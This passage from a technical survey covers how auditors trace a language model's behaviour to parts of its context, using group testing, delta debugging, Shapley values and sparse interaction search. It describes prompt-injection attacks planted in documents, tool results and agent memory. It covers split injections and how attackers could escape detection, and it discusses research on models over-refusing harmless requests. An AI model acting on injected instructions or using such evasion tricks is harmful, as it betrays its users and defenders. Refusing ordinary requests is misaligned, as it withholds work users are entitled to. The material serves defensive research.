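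Wang and Guruswami's own method comes close to this limit when the problem is very large. It first splits the items into as many teams as there are causes and tests random halves of each team. At p = 0.2, about 20% of the tests are positive for a team with no cause, 50% for a team with one, and at least 65% for a team with more. The method reshuffles teams with more than one cause until none remain. It then gives each member of a team its own pattern of tests, chosen so that the patterns remain distinguishable even after some results have flipped. For two causes among 128 passages, the first stage could easily add more queries than the rest of the method eliminates, so the figure of 47 queries is more useful as a benchmark than as a plan.

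The calculations also assume that every reply errs independently and that the rates stay at 80% and 20% whichever other passages appear with the cause. If those passages lower a test's rate, taking more samples of the same test will not correct for this.

### Causes that hide from a test

An auditor can test a group by keeping only that group, and count the test as positive if the behaviour appears. Or the auditor can delete the group, and count the test as positive if the behaviour stops. Which of these works depends on how the causes combine:

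| | Keeping only the group is positive if it contains | Deleting the group is positive if it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Either passage is enough | at least one of them | both of them |
| The model needs both passages | both of them | at least one of them |

Group testing assumes the "at least one" rule, so deletion tests can miss two copies of the same fact. Deleting one leaves the other in place, which is also why leave-one-out scores both at zero. Keep-only tests can miss two passages that work only as a pair. The first split of 128 passages separates a random pair about half the time, so these problems can arise early. Testing each half alone distinguishes the two cases. If both halves trigger the behaviour, each contains a sufficient cause. If neither does, the behaviour probably needs something from both.

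One search can handle both cases. The auditor uses binary search over the 128 possible end points to find the shortest opening stretch of the context that triggers the behaviour, which takes seven tests. The last passage in that stretch must be a cause, because the behaviour disappears without it. The auditor keeps this passage in every later prompt and searches for the shortest stretch of earlier passages that, together with it, triggers the behaviour. If no earlier passages are needed, the passage is sufficient alone, and the auditor can delete it and look for further copies. Otherwise, the auditor can find its partner in at most seven more tests.

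The second half of that search uses an idea from threshold group testing, where a test is positive only if the group contains at least t causes. Van der Hofstad, Müller and Riddlesden (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Threshold Group Testing*, point out that adding t − 1 known causes to every group turns threshold tests into ordinary ones. They also show that, in a standard random one-shot design, a higher threshold requires no more tests when causes are rare, and fewer when causes are somewhat more common. For thresholds above two, part of the proof depends on an unproved conjecture. When causes make up a fixed share of all items, their results suggest that threshold tests are harder to use than ordinary ones.

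A real prompt may have no sharp threshold. One cause might trigger the behaviour sometimes, and two nearly always. Tran and colleagues describe an earlier result by Peter Damaschke for tests whose outcome is arbitrary when the number of causes falls between a lower and an upper threshold. If one cause gives an arbitrary outcome and two always give a positive one, the auditor can't identify the causes exactly, but can get to within one wrongly identified passage and one missed cause. When there are only two causes, that can mean missing half of them. The threshold model also treats causes as interchangeable. If passages A and B work as a pair, and so do C and D, the model wrongly predicts that A and C will work too.

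All of these methods can fail when a passage suppresses the behaviour. Suppose one passage raises the rate from 20% to 80%, but a warning elsewhere in the context brings it down to 40%. If the auditor samples a group containing both passages 11 times and takes a majority vote, the group tests negative about 75% of the time, and the auditor discards the cause. Lowering the cut-off from 50% to 30% and taking more samples would help, but a strong suppressor can still hide a cause completely. The sycophancy experiments suggest this can happen in practice, because the same pressure raised the rate of giving in under one system prompt and lowered it under another.

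### Splitting and pruning a long context

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, adapt group testing to long contexts by replacing yes-or-no results with scores. Their method finds the K passages that contributed most to an output, with K = 5 by default:

1. Split the context in half repeatedly until there are more than K groups.
2. Score each group by how much it raises the probability of the original output when added to other groups, averaged over random orders of adding them.
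3. Keep the K groups with the highest scores and delete the rest.
4. Split each remaining group in half and repeat until every group is a single passage.

Because step 2 tests each group together with others, the method can find passages that have an effect only as a pair. It also averages only the highest fifth of each group's contributions and combines the result with leave-one-out scores and scores for each group alone. The number of queries grows with K × log n instead of n. For an 18,400-word story cut into 184 passages, 20 random orders take at most about 1,160 model evaluations, compared with 3,680 for scoring every passage the same way. The prompts also get shorter as the method discards groups.

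The main tests hid a malicious instruction at five random places in documents of 10,000 to 18,000 words. The instruction told Llama 3.1 8B to give a particular wrong answer. Precision is the share of the five accused passages that contained injected text:

| Method | Precision on three document sets | Seconds per output on the first set |
|---|---|---|
| *TracLLM* | 0.94, 0.96, 0.98 | 404 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94, 0.95, 0.98 | 4 |
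| ContextCite, 500 masks | 0.72, 0.78, 0.90 | 411 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17, 0.21, 0.19 | 192 |

Leave-one-out fails because removing one of the five copies of the instruction leaves four that still mislead the model. Testing each passage alone was as accurate as *TracLLM* and about a hundred times faster, because any one copy was enough to mislead the model and a prompt with one passage is very short. Binary splitting also processes more text than testing passages alone. Its two searches through 128 passages process 64 + 32 + … + 1 = 127 passages each, or 254 in total, while 128 single-passage prompts process 128. Group testing therefore uses fewer queries than testing passages alone, but it doesn't reduce the total text processed unless every prompt also carries long fixed instructions. Leave-one-out processes far more text than either, at 128 × 127 = 16,256 passages.

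Testing passages one at a time fails when an attack is split between two of them. In one experiment, one injected text gave Bob's favourite phrase, and another told the model to answer with Bob's favourite phrase. *TracLLM* found 95% of the malicious passages, while single-passage tests found 14%. The researchers treated the model, GPT-4o-mini, as a black box and measured how closely the wording of each new reply matched the original reply. An auditor can therefore use the method without access to probabilities, though this version was tested on fewer attacks.

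Wang and colleagues prove that their search finds every cause if any one of them is enough to produce the behaviour, or if all of them are needed, as long as K is at least the number of causes. They conclude that an attacker would find it hard to mislead the model and also escape the search. But the proof assumes exact scores and covers only those two cases, so an attacker could try mixing the two cases or adding text that suppresses the behaviour in some combinations.

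### Delta debugging

Programmers face a similar problem when a large input file crashes a program and they want the smallest piece that still crashes it. Delta debugging, which Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt developed for this purpose, deletes blocks of the input and keeps each deletion after which the program still crashes. The result is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single remaining element stops the crash.

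Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DDOR*, use it to study over-refusal, where a model rejects a harmless request that looks dangerous. Their version works as follows:

1. Split the prompt into two blocks.
2. Delete each block in turn and send the remainder to the model.
3. If the model still refuses, keep the shorter prompt and go back to step 2, with one block fewer but never fewer than two.
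4. If no deletion preserves the refusal, double the number of blocks.
5. Stop when the blocks are single words and none can go.

One of their examples is "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" If the model refuses whenever a prompt contains "kill", deleting the first five words ends the refusal and deleting the last six does not. The search then narrows to "How do I kill a", "I kill a", "kill a", and finally "kill", which it reaches after six tests. Deleting the 11 words one at a time would have taken 11 tests.

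On real benchmarks, delta debugging no longer saves queries compared with leave-one-out. Over six models, it averaged 10.6 queries on prompts with a mean length of 8.5 words, and 17.7 queries on prompts with a mean length of 18.4 words. Leave-one-out would have needed about as many. Many of the triggers were phrases such as "access restricted data", and proving that a phrase is 1-minimal takes a test for every word in it. In the worst case, the number of tests grows with the square of the prompt's length, because each successful deletion restarts the round. On short prompts, delta debugging is still useful because it returns a fragment that causes a refusal by itself, which leave-one-out cannot guarantee.

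To check the fragments, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o reword only the trigger ("kill" became "terminate") and sent the prompts again. This removed 86% of the refusals on one benchmark, XSTest, but only 52% on the harder OR-Bench, where rewording the whole prompt removed 64%. One likely reason is that some prompts have two triggers. The search deletes one early, because the other still causes a refusal, and returns only the one that remains. Rewording that one leaves the other in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues also point out that some OR-Bench requests are truly harmful, so a refusal may be correct. The experiment has no control in which GPT-4o rewords a random fragment of the same length, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from finding the right words.

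Delta debugging normally assumes that responses are monotone, meaning that if a set of words triggers a refusal, any larger set containing it does too. Zhou and colleagues accept that prompts can violate this, and that a fragment may trigger a refusal for a different reason than the full prompt does. They therefore describe the fragment they find as a minimal sufficient trigger, not the root cause.

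Errors are also hard to undo. The researchers had the target model always choose the most probable token, and they used a small model to classify each reply as a refusal or an answer. Human experts disagreed with 6 of its 200 refusal labels and none of its 200 answer labels. The search accepts a deletion only when the reply is labeled a refusal, so if 3% of those labels are wrong, a search that accepts five deletions has about a 14% chance of deleting part of the trigger.

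Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, handle unstable replies more cautiously. They shortened a 1,749-character worked example that teaches a model to turn programming requests into logical formulas. They accepted a deletion only if the model reproduced its original formulas for two requests, and then did so again on a repeat. If the repeat failed, they marked the result as unresolved. Across six open models and two temperature settings (which control how random the replies are), the search removed 65% of the characters on average, ranging from 38% for Mistral-Small-24B to 87% for Llama-3.3-70B.

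They then ran each shortened example ten more times. Four of the six models reproduced their original formulas every time with random sampling off, but only three did with it on. A search that tries many deletions tends to accept some by luck, since a version that works half the time still passes two checks a quarter of the time. Repeating the final version ten times helps catch these errors and takes few extra runs.

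Which text can be removed also depends on the model. The example shortened for Qwen-2.5-32b without sampling produced no valid output on any of the other five models. Even for the same model, the search removed 56% of the text with sampling on, compared with 70% with it off. An auditor should therefore treat text as removable only for the model and search tested, and should not take this as proof that the text had no influence.

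*SkillReducer* (2026) applies delta debugging to the descriptions that help an AI agent choose among its skills. It removes clauses as long as the agent still picks the right skill. Delta debugging suits this task well because the aim is a short description that works, and it doesn't matter if another equally short one exists.

### Tracing an agent's action to a tool result

An agent reads web pages, emails and files through its tools, and any of them may contain an attacker's instructions. After a suspicious action, such as sending a file to a stranger, a defender needs to know which tool result caused it. *AttriGuard* (2026) argues for directly testing how tool results influence the agent's actions, because filters that look for suspicious wording fail when attackers rephrase their instructions to look like ordinary workflow steps.

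Defenders have little time for tests while an agent is working. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs leave-one-out only when the agent is about to take a privileged action. It compares the influence of each untrusted segment with that of the user's request, and cleans a segment only if the segment's influence dominates. However, an attacker who plants the same instruction in two tool results could lower the score of both, as the five copies did in the *TracLLM* experiments.

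*ActGuard* (2026) reduces this risk by merging chunks of text that say nearly the same thing, so that they are masked together. When an agent picks an unexpected tool, the system retrieves the chunks most relevant to the proposed action and masks only those. It then measures how much each chunk shifts the agent toward the proposed tool over a reference tool. Merging should work against copied instructions, but if two differently worded injections have the same aim, masking one could still leave the other to produce the same tool choice, so neither would appear to matter.

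*PromptLocate* (2025) searches for injected text by running an imperfect detector on groups of segments. Removing the text it finds sharply reduces the attacks' success, even when some peripheral injected text remains.

After an incident, defenders have time for a longer search. Wang and colleagues tested *TracLLM* on an agent that works with health records and consults 50 past cases from its memory, three of which an attacker had planted. The search found 98–100% of the planted cases across five kinds of attack. Removing the five most suspicious cases cut the attacks' success rates from 74–93% to at most 7%.

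The order of events, which ordinary group testing does not use, can further reduce the number of tests needed. Fariha and colleagues designed a method for finding the root cause of intermittent software failures. It collects logs of successful and failed runs and keeps the events that occur in every failure and in no success. It then draws a graph of possible causes, in which an event can cause only later ones, and repairs groups of events to see whether the failure stops. Because the graph links the events, each test can also show whether some of the unrepaired events are causes. In six real applications, the method found the root cause with fewer interventions than adaptive group testing.

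An agent's log has a similar order, from tool result to plan to action, so a defender could try the same approach. But the method assumes a single root cause, so it does not support redundant ones. It also needs events that occur in every failed run and in no successful run. An injection that works 80% of the time would not qualify, because it also appears in the runs where the agent ignored it.

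## How do Shapley values differ from factorial effects?

The *TracLLM* search scored each group of passages by adding the groups to the prompt in random orders and averaging how much each one raised the probability of the output. The average over every possible order is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. It is now one of the most popular scores for explaining machine-learning models. A main effect is also an average of the changes a part makes when it joins other parts. The two scores differ in how much weight they give to each combination of the other parts.

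### Averaging over orders

Let v(S) be the response when the prompt contains the set of parts S, out of d parts in all. The Shapley value of part i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of all d! orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. With three parts, i comes first in a third of the orders and last in a third. In the remaining third it comes second, behind each of the other two parts equally often.

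In the health assistant example, the user's claim to be a doctor raises the rate of giving in by 4 points when it joins an empty prompt, by 4 after the invented study, by 4 after the supportive instruction, and by 12 after both. Its Shapley value is

4/3 + 4/6 + 4/6 + 12/3 ≈ 6.7 points.

The main effect weights the four cases equally and comes to (4 + 4 + 4 + 12)/4 = 6 points.

Shapley values have four properties, and Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, note that no other score has them all:

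- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the response to the full prompt minus the response to the empty one.
- **Symmetry:** two parts that always make the same difference get the same value.
- **Null player:** a part that never changes the response gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if a response is the sum of two other responses, each part's value is the sum of its two values.

Main effects satisfy every Shapley axiom except efficiency, which requires the values to add up to the total change. The three Shapley values in the example are about 6.7, 12.7 and 18.7, which add up to the full 38-point change from 4% to 42%. The main effects of 6, 12 and 18 add up to 36 points, 2 short of the total.

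### The link to factorial effects

Shapley values and main effects can both be computed from the expansion f(x) = Σ β_T ∏ x_i, where x_i is +1 when part i is present and −1 when it is absent. The main effect of part i is the average change in f when the part is added, which equals 2β_i, where β_i is the coefficient of x_i alone. Game theorists call this average the Banzhaf value.

For the Shapley value, additivity lets us treat each term separately. Parts outside T never change the term, so they get nothing, and the parts in T get equal shares by symmetry. By efficiency, the shares add up to the term's value in the full prompt minus its value in the empty one. The term equals β_T in the full prompt. In the empty prompt it is a product of |T| minus signs, so it equals β_T if T has an even number of parts and −β_T if T has an odd number. The difference is 0 for even sets and 2β_T for odd ones,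 which gives

φ_i = 2 Σ β_T / |T|, summed over the sets T of odd size that contain i.

For the doctor's claim, this is 2(3 + 1/3) ≈ 6.7, as before. Doubling or removing the 10-point interaction between the invented study and the supportive instruction wouldn't change any Shapley value if the other coefficients stayed the same. If a response has no interactions among three or more parts, its Shapley values equal its main effects.

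This seems to contradict the common description of Shapley values as sharing out interactions among the parts involved. The difference comes from the coding. With levels coded 0 and 1, the same eight rates give

f = 4 + 4a + 2b + 8c + 16bc + 8abc.

In 0/1 coding, every coefficient contributes to the Shapley values, whatever its order, and is divided equally among the parts it involves. The study has a Shapley value of 2 + 16/2 + 8/3 ≈ 12.7 points, the same as in ±1 coding. The coefficient of 16 measures how much the study and the instruction together add beyond their separate effects in an otherwise empty prompt. In ±1 coding, each of their main effects already includes half of that amount, so none of it remains to be divided.

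Herren and colleagues use the terms of the functional ANOVA to derive a similar equal split for SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley explanations. But SHAP usually compares an input with typical data, so it averages over an absent feature's possible values instead of deleting the feature. In the health assistant example, it would compare the full prompt with the average of all eight runs, 16%, instead of with the empty prompt. The values become Σ β_T/|T| over sets of every size, or about 4.3, 9.3 and 12.3 points. They add up to 42 − 16 = 26, and two-factor interactions now affect them even in ±1 coding. An auditor who reads a published Shapley value therefore needs to know how absent features were handled.

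### When any two of three passages convince the model

Suppose a context can contain three passages, and the model gives a certain answer exactly when at least two are present. Adding a passage changes whether the model gives that answer only if one of the other two is present without the other. This is true in two of the four possible combinations of the other passages, so each main effect is 1/2. When the passages are added in random order, a passage makes this difference only if it is added second, so each Shapley value is 1/3.

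The expansion gives the same figures. The response is

f = 1/2 + (x_A + x_B + x_C)/4 − x_A x_B x_C/4,

so the main effect is 2 × 1/4 = 1/2, and the Shapley value is 2(1/4 − 1/12) = 1/3.

The table compares this rule with three others that also take the response from 0 to 1:

| Rule | Leave-one-out | Main effect | Shapley value | Interaction of two passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one passage is enough | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 | −1/4 |
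| Any two are enough | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| All three are needed | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | +1/4 |
| Each passage adds a third | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The Shapley value is 1/3 in every row, because three interchangeable passages must share a total of 1 equally. An auditor therefore can't use it to learn how the passages combine. The main effects differ between some rows, but they are the same whether one passage is enough or all three are needed.

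Even a regression with every two-factor interaction would miss how the factors interact under the two-of-three rule. A and B are both required when C is absent, but either one is enough when C is present. These opposite interactions average to zero, so only the three-factor term captures them.

### Which score answers which question

Leave-one-out suits an auditor who wants to know whether removing one passage would change an answer. Main effects suit factors that vary in use. For example, some users claim to be doctors and some don't, so the average effect of the claim over the other conditions describes something that happens. Shapley values suit the division of a total, such as when a search company wants to pay publishers according to how much their articles contributed to an answer. Efficiency matters in that case because the payments have to add up to the total. It matters much less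 to an auditor who is only looking for the cause of a behaviour.

The scores also treat repeated information differently. If any one of five copies of a fact is enough to move the response by 85 points, each copy has a main effect of about 5 points and a Shapley value of 85/5 = 17 points.

A formula from the 1970s helps to explain the gap. For a set S of s parts, the weight in the Shapley formula equals

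∫₀¹ p^s (1 − p)^(d−1−s) dp.

The Shapley weight of a set S is the probability of drawing S if the auditor picks a keep rate p uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then keeps each of the other parts with probability p. Ordinary random masking fixes p at one half. When p varies, some masks are nearly empty, which makes them likely to delete all the other copies of a repeated part. An auditor who expects a lot of repetition can therefore vary the keep rate even if they don't care about fairness.

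### Estimation as a choice of runs

An exact calculation takes 2^d runs, so in practice the auditor can run only some of them. Permutation sampling follows the definition directly. The auditor draws a random order, starts with the empty prompt, adds the parts one by one and records each change. The changes along one order add up to the total, provided the auditor uses each run's result for both of the changes it belongs to. But each order measures each part only once, so with 98 sentences, ten orders take almost 1,000 runs and give only ten measurements per sentence.

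KernelSHAP, which came out with the SHAP software in 2017, lets every run contribute to every estimate. It fits an additive surrogate model by weighted regression. Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, give the weight of a run that contains the set S as

(d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)],

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and full prompts, which forces the fit to match both exactly. If the regression covers every set, its coefficients are the Shapley values. An additive regression that weights all 2^d runs equally has the main effects as its coefficients, so the two scores come from the same regression with different weights. The masks in ContextCite follow the equal weighting, apart from its LASSO penalty.

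Instead of running every set, KernelSHAP samples sets in proportion to their weights. Musco and Witter argue that this choice is only a heuristic, and they sample by leverage scores instead. A run's leverage score measures how strongly it can influence a regression. They prove that here it depends only on the number of parts in the run, and that each size has the same total score. The auditor therefore picks a size from 1 to d − 1 at random, picks a random set of that size, and corrects for the sampling probabilities in the regression. For ten parts, the three methods distribute their runs as follows:

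| Parts kept, out of ten | Random masking | KernelSHAP | Leverage scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10 | 0.2% | run separately | run separately |
| 1 or 9 | 2% | 39% | 22% |
| 2 or 8 | 9% | 22% | 22% |
| 3 or 7 | 23% | 17% | 22% |
| 4 or 6 | 41% | 15% | 22% |
| 5 | 25% | 7% | 11% |

Musco and Witter prove that a number of runs proportional to d log d is enough for an additive fit almost as good as the best possible one. That doesn't guarantee accurate Shapley values for every response. Their error bound grows as the best additive fit gets worse, and in their experiments all the regression methods became less accurate as that fit worsened. Strong interactions therefore make Shapley values harder to estimate, although the interactions can't be identified from the values themselves.

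In tests on tree-based models for eight data sets, leverage sampling had on average about half the error of the optimised KernelSHAP in the SHAP software. On the hardest data set, with ten runs per feature, the mean squared error relative to the size of the true values was 0.118 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the optimised version and 0.014 for leverage sampling.

Shapley values also cost more than main effects when the auditor has to count behaviours. Suppose the auditor has measured the empty and full prompts accurately and spreads n further queries according to either set of Shapley weights. Sampling noise then gives each value a variance of about

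2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1)) × (d − 1)/d × σ²/n,

where σ² is the variance of a single query. For 98 parts this is about 10σ²/n, compared with 4σ²/n for a main effect from a balanced design. Equal precision therefore takes about two and a half times as many queries.

### Pairing a mask with its complement

In paired sampling, whenever the auditor runs a mask, they also run its complement, which keeps exactly the parts that the mask deleted. In ±1 coding this reverses every level, so each pair is a run and its mirror image, as in a foldover. Half the difference between the two responses is

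[f(x) − f(−x)]/2 = Σ β_T ∏ x_i, summed over the sets T of odd size.

All the even terms cancel, and the Shapley value doesn't depend on them. In the health assistant example, run 4 contains the doctor's claim and the study, and its mirror image, run 5, contains only the supportive instruction. Half their difference is (10 − 12)/2 = −1, which equals the signed sum of the odd terms, 3 + 6 − 9 − 1.

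The gain from pairing is easiest to calculate for main effects and ordinary random masks. In an additive fit, the interactions act as noise whose variance is the sum of their squared coefficients, here 1² + 1² + 5² + 1² = 28. With n independent runs, they add about 28/n to the error variance of each coefficient. Pairing removes the three two-factor terms and leaves a variance of 1, spread over n/2 pairs, which gives 2/n. This reduces the error variance due to interactions by a factor of 14. Noise in the replies contributes σ²/n with or without pairing.

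Pairing doesn't always help. Under the two-of-three rule, a mask and its complement always give opposite results, so the auditor learns nothing from the second run. The rule's only interaction involves all three factors, and pairing doubles its contribution to the variance. Covert and Lee prove that pairing reduces the variance of one version of KernelSHAP, but their proof requires a condition on the response that doesn't always hold.

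Over four data sets, paired KernelSHAP needed on average about a ninth as many samples as the original to reach the same accuracy. In each of Musco and Witter's tests of different sample sizes, pairing cut their method's error by a factor of about four or more. All these tests used models of tabular data.

The SHAP software begins with the most extreme pairs of runs, each consisting of one part on its own and the full input with that part removed. Together with the empty and full prompts, these are the 2d + 2 runs of a folded-over leave-one-out design. Herren and colleagues show that these runs already give exact (that is, unbiased) Shapley values if the response has no interactions among three or more parts. However, each estimate depends mainly on a few runs, so with 98 parts and noisy replies its variance is dozens of times that of an estimate from a balanced design of the same size.

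### Choosing each run from earlier results

All these schemes treat the parts alike, so they may spend as many runs on irrelevant passages as on important ones. Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues (2026), in *ShaplEIG*, choose runs one at a time instead:

1. Make a small initial set of runs.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, a surrogate model that predicts the response to every untried run and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. It treats two runs as similar if they differ in few parts, and it learns how much each part matters.
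3. For each candidate run, calculate the expected information gain, which is how much its result should reduce the uncertainty about all the Shapley values together.
4. Make the run with the largest gain, refit the model and repeat.

The information gain depends on which runs the auditor has made. Their results affect it only by changing the model's estimate of how important each part is. If that estimate were not updated, the auditor could plan every run in advance, as in a classical optimal design.

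The researchers tested the method on 15 problems with 8 to 101 parts, using up to 512 evaluations. The problems included measuring feature importance in a model of tabular data, valuing subsets of training data, measuring the importance of training settings, and explaining image classifiers. The method had the best overall accuracy, and the established estimators beat it only briefly and by small margins. The same Gaussian process often gave much worse results with randomly chosen runs, so the choice of runs accounts for a good part of the gain. On the largest problems, the method did slightly worse than other ways of choosing runs during about the first 100 steps, and refitting the Gaussian process could take up to 25 minutes per step.

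*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) removes most of that overhead. It relearns the importance of the parts only when the number of runs reaches a power of two, which saves more time on the larger problems than any other change. The next largest saving on those problems comes from modelling only the odd part of the response, an idea taken from OddSHAP. OddSHAP runs masks in complementary pairs and fits a polynomial with only odd terms to the half-differences. *ShapleyOG* does the same with a Gaussian process, which halves the number of data points to fit. The researchers prove that, for fixed model settings, discarding the even part loses no information about the Shapley values.

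On 15 problems, this cut the computing time outside the runs by a factor of 233 to 1,634, with about the same average accuracy. For one problem with 101 features, that time fell from 18 hours to less than a minute. Averaged over the problems, *ShapleyOG* was more accurate than every non-adaptive method at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations. It sometimes needed about half as many evaluations as OddSHAP, its strongest competitor. The extra computation was worthwhile once an evaluation took a tenth of a second or more, and a query to a large language model usually takes longer.

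Neither study tested prompts with sampled replies. In the closest problem, DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify sentiment, scored a 14-token film review with different subsets of its tokens masked. With 256 evaluations, *ShapleyOG* had a slightly lower relative squared error (0.021) than leverage sampling (0.024) or a method based on decision trees (0.022).

Both methods also assume by default that the response has almost no noise, which is reasonable for log-probabilities. An auditor who counts behaviours would have to specify how noisy each rate is, or the methods would treat chance differences between replies as real effects. Rundel and colleagues show that their theory still holds with independent, normally distributed noise, but their experiments don't test how well the method performs with such noise.

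### Shapley values when replies are random

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) ask in *llmSHAP* which Shapley properties still hold when a language model samples its replies. Their response variable is a number calculated from the reply, such as its similarity in meaning to the reply to the full prompt.

The standard formula uses most sets several times. For example, the prompt with only part A is the "after" case when A joins the empty prompt and the "before" case when B joins A. If the auditor sends a new query each time, the two results will usually differ and won't cancel in the total. The values then no longer add up to the difference between the results for the full and empty prompts, so efficiency fails. Naudot and colleagues restore it by caching the first result for each set and reusing it.

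Caching also reduces the number of queries from d × 2^d, when each part's value is calculated separately, to 2^d. For three parts, that is 8 queries instead of 24. Caching makes the errors in different parts' values cancel in the total, but with one result per set, it doesn't make any single value more accurate, because each part's formula uses every set only once. The auditor can improve that accuracy by using the saved queries to repeat measurements.

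Naudot and colleagues count symmetry and the null-player property as satisfied with or without caching, but only conditionally on the measured results. Under the null-player property, a part gets zero if adding it changes none of those results. When replies are sampled, a part that has no effect will almost never meet that condition. Suppose an auditor measures all eight runs of a three-part prompt with a standard error of 4 points each. An irrelevant part will then typically get a Shapley value about 3 points above or below zero. The properties hold exactly for the measured results, but these are noisy, so the auditor still needs standard errors.

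The Shapley value is more useful when defined in terms of the average response to each prompt. Covert and Lee point out that the Shapley values of the average response equal the average of the Shapley values over the random outcomes. The auditor therefore doesn't need an accurate average for every mask. They can measure the empty and full prompts carefully, then use a new random mask for every other query, and the regression will average out the noise. In tests on tabular data, this approach was much faster than first estimating the average for each set of features, which was too slow to finish.

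Naudot and colleagues also propose a method that takes less computation by sliding a window along the prompt. It calculates Shapley values for the parts inside the window while keeping everything outside it, then averages each part's values over all the windows that contain it. A window of one part is equivalent to leave-one-out, and a window as long as the prompt gives the full Shapley values. They show that intermediate windows can violate efficiency and symmetry. For an auditor, repeated information is probably the bigger problem. If two copies of a fact are farther apart than the window is long, one copy is always present while the method tests the other, so both get a value of zero.

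An auditor who knows how the passages combine doesn't need to test combinations. Suppose any set of passages gives the same response as its best passage alone, and the empty prompt gives 0%. Passage A alone gives 90%, B alone 60% and C alone 30%. All three passages can provide the first 30 points, so they get 10 each. A and B split the next 30, and A gets the last 30. The Shapley values for A, B and C are therefore 55, 25 and 10 points, and finding them takes only three single-passage runs and one run with the empty prompt. This shortcut fails when the model has to combine passages, as in the split attack in the *TracLLM* experiments. A run with all the passages together partly checks the assumption, because a response well above 90% would show that the best passage alone doesn't explain the answer.

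## How can interactions be found among hundreds of inputs?

A context of 100 passages contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. An ordinary regression needs at least one run per coefficient, so estimating every effect up to the triples would take at least 166,751 runs. Combinations of four or five passages would add 79 million coefficients. ContextCite and most screening designs avoid the problem by fitting only main effects. To find interactions as well, researchers assume that at most a few hundred coefficients in the expansion f(x) = Σ β_T ∏ x_i are large, and search for those. Computer scientists call the β_T Fourier coefficients, and a method that recovers only the large ones is called a sparse Fourier transform.

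### Sorting effects into bins

Aliasing can be useful, although it was a defect in the eight-run design for seven parts. That design groups all 128 coefficients into eight bins of 16, and each column's estimate gives the total of one bin. If most coefficients are close to zero, a bin with a large total probably contains only one large coefficient, which the auditor then has to identify.

Take the bin in which D seemed to add 6 points. If effects of three or more parts are negligible, the suspects are D, AB, CG and EF. The auditor repeats the eight runs with certain parts reversed, so that they are present wherever the plan has them absent and absent wherever it has them present. The auditor then recalculates the estimate using D's original column of signs. An effect changes sign if an odd number of its parts are reversed, so two repeats are enough to tell these four suspects apart:

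| Suspect | Original runs | A and C reversed | A and E reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | + | + | + |
| AB | + | − | − |
| CG | + | − | + |
| EF | + | + | − |

In that example, A added 10 points, A and B interacted by 6, and nothing else mattered. With A and C reversed, runs 1, 4, 5 and 8 have rates of 22, 12, 22 and 12%, and the other four have 18, 28, 18 and 28%, so the estimate is 17 − 23 = −6. Reversing A and E also gives −6. Only AB fits, and finding it took 24 runs. (The same two repeats don't separate the suspects in every bin, so a full search needs more of them.)

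The repeats also show when two large effects share a bin. If D added 4 points, the three estimates would be 10, −2 and −2. A single effect can change sign between repeats but not size, so the auditor would know that this bin needs further testing.

### SPEX

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, apply this idea to inputs of up to about 1,000 parts. For 100 parts, their usual settings work as follows:

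1. Choose 256 runs that sort all the coefficients into 256 bins. Do this three times with different random groupings.
2. Repeat each set of runs 40 times, each time with a different group of parts reversed.
3. Use the pattern of signs in each bin to work out which parts produced its total.
4. Subtract each effect found from its bins in all three groupings. This may leave another effect alone in a bin, so repeat step 3 until nothing new appears.

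The total is 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 queries. The auditor can send them all at once, because no run depends on an earlier result.

The groups in step 2 come from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code used in digital communications. Noise, including from the small coefficients in a bin, can make some of the 40 signs wrong. The decoder is guaranteed to succeed if the number of parts in the effect plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. It is therefore guaranteed to identify a pair with up to three wrong signs, but an effect of five parts only if every sign is correct.

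Kang and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, with words as the parts, and on two sets of reading questions. DROP asks questions about a paragraph, again with words as the parts, and HotpotQA asks questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles, with sentences as the parts. They measured R², the share of the variation in the model's response over 10,000 new random masks that each surrogate model predicted:

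| Inputs | Main effects only | Main effects and all pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 0.62 | not feasible | 0.76 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.44 | not feasible | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | not feasible | 0.63 |

Interactions clearly matter in these tasks. But for the shorter inputs, a regression that included every pair did almost as well as SPEX, and slightly better on HotpotQA. Kang and colleagues accept that listing the interactions is practical when the input is short and the interactions involve few parts. They suggest that a more refined SPEX would determine in each case whether to list them.

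Kang and colleagues also applied SPEX to the log-probabilities of GPT-4o mini's answers to study a mistake it made. In an altered version of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still got the question wrong 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction between both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. They did not test this by rewording all four together. They did edit the same question for a small Llama model, and deleting the last sentence, about not having stretched, raised its accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%.

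### Deleting groups instead of reversing them

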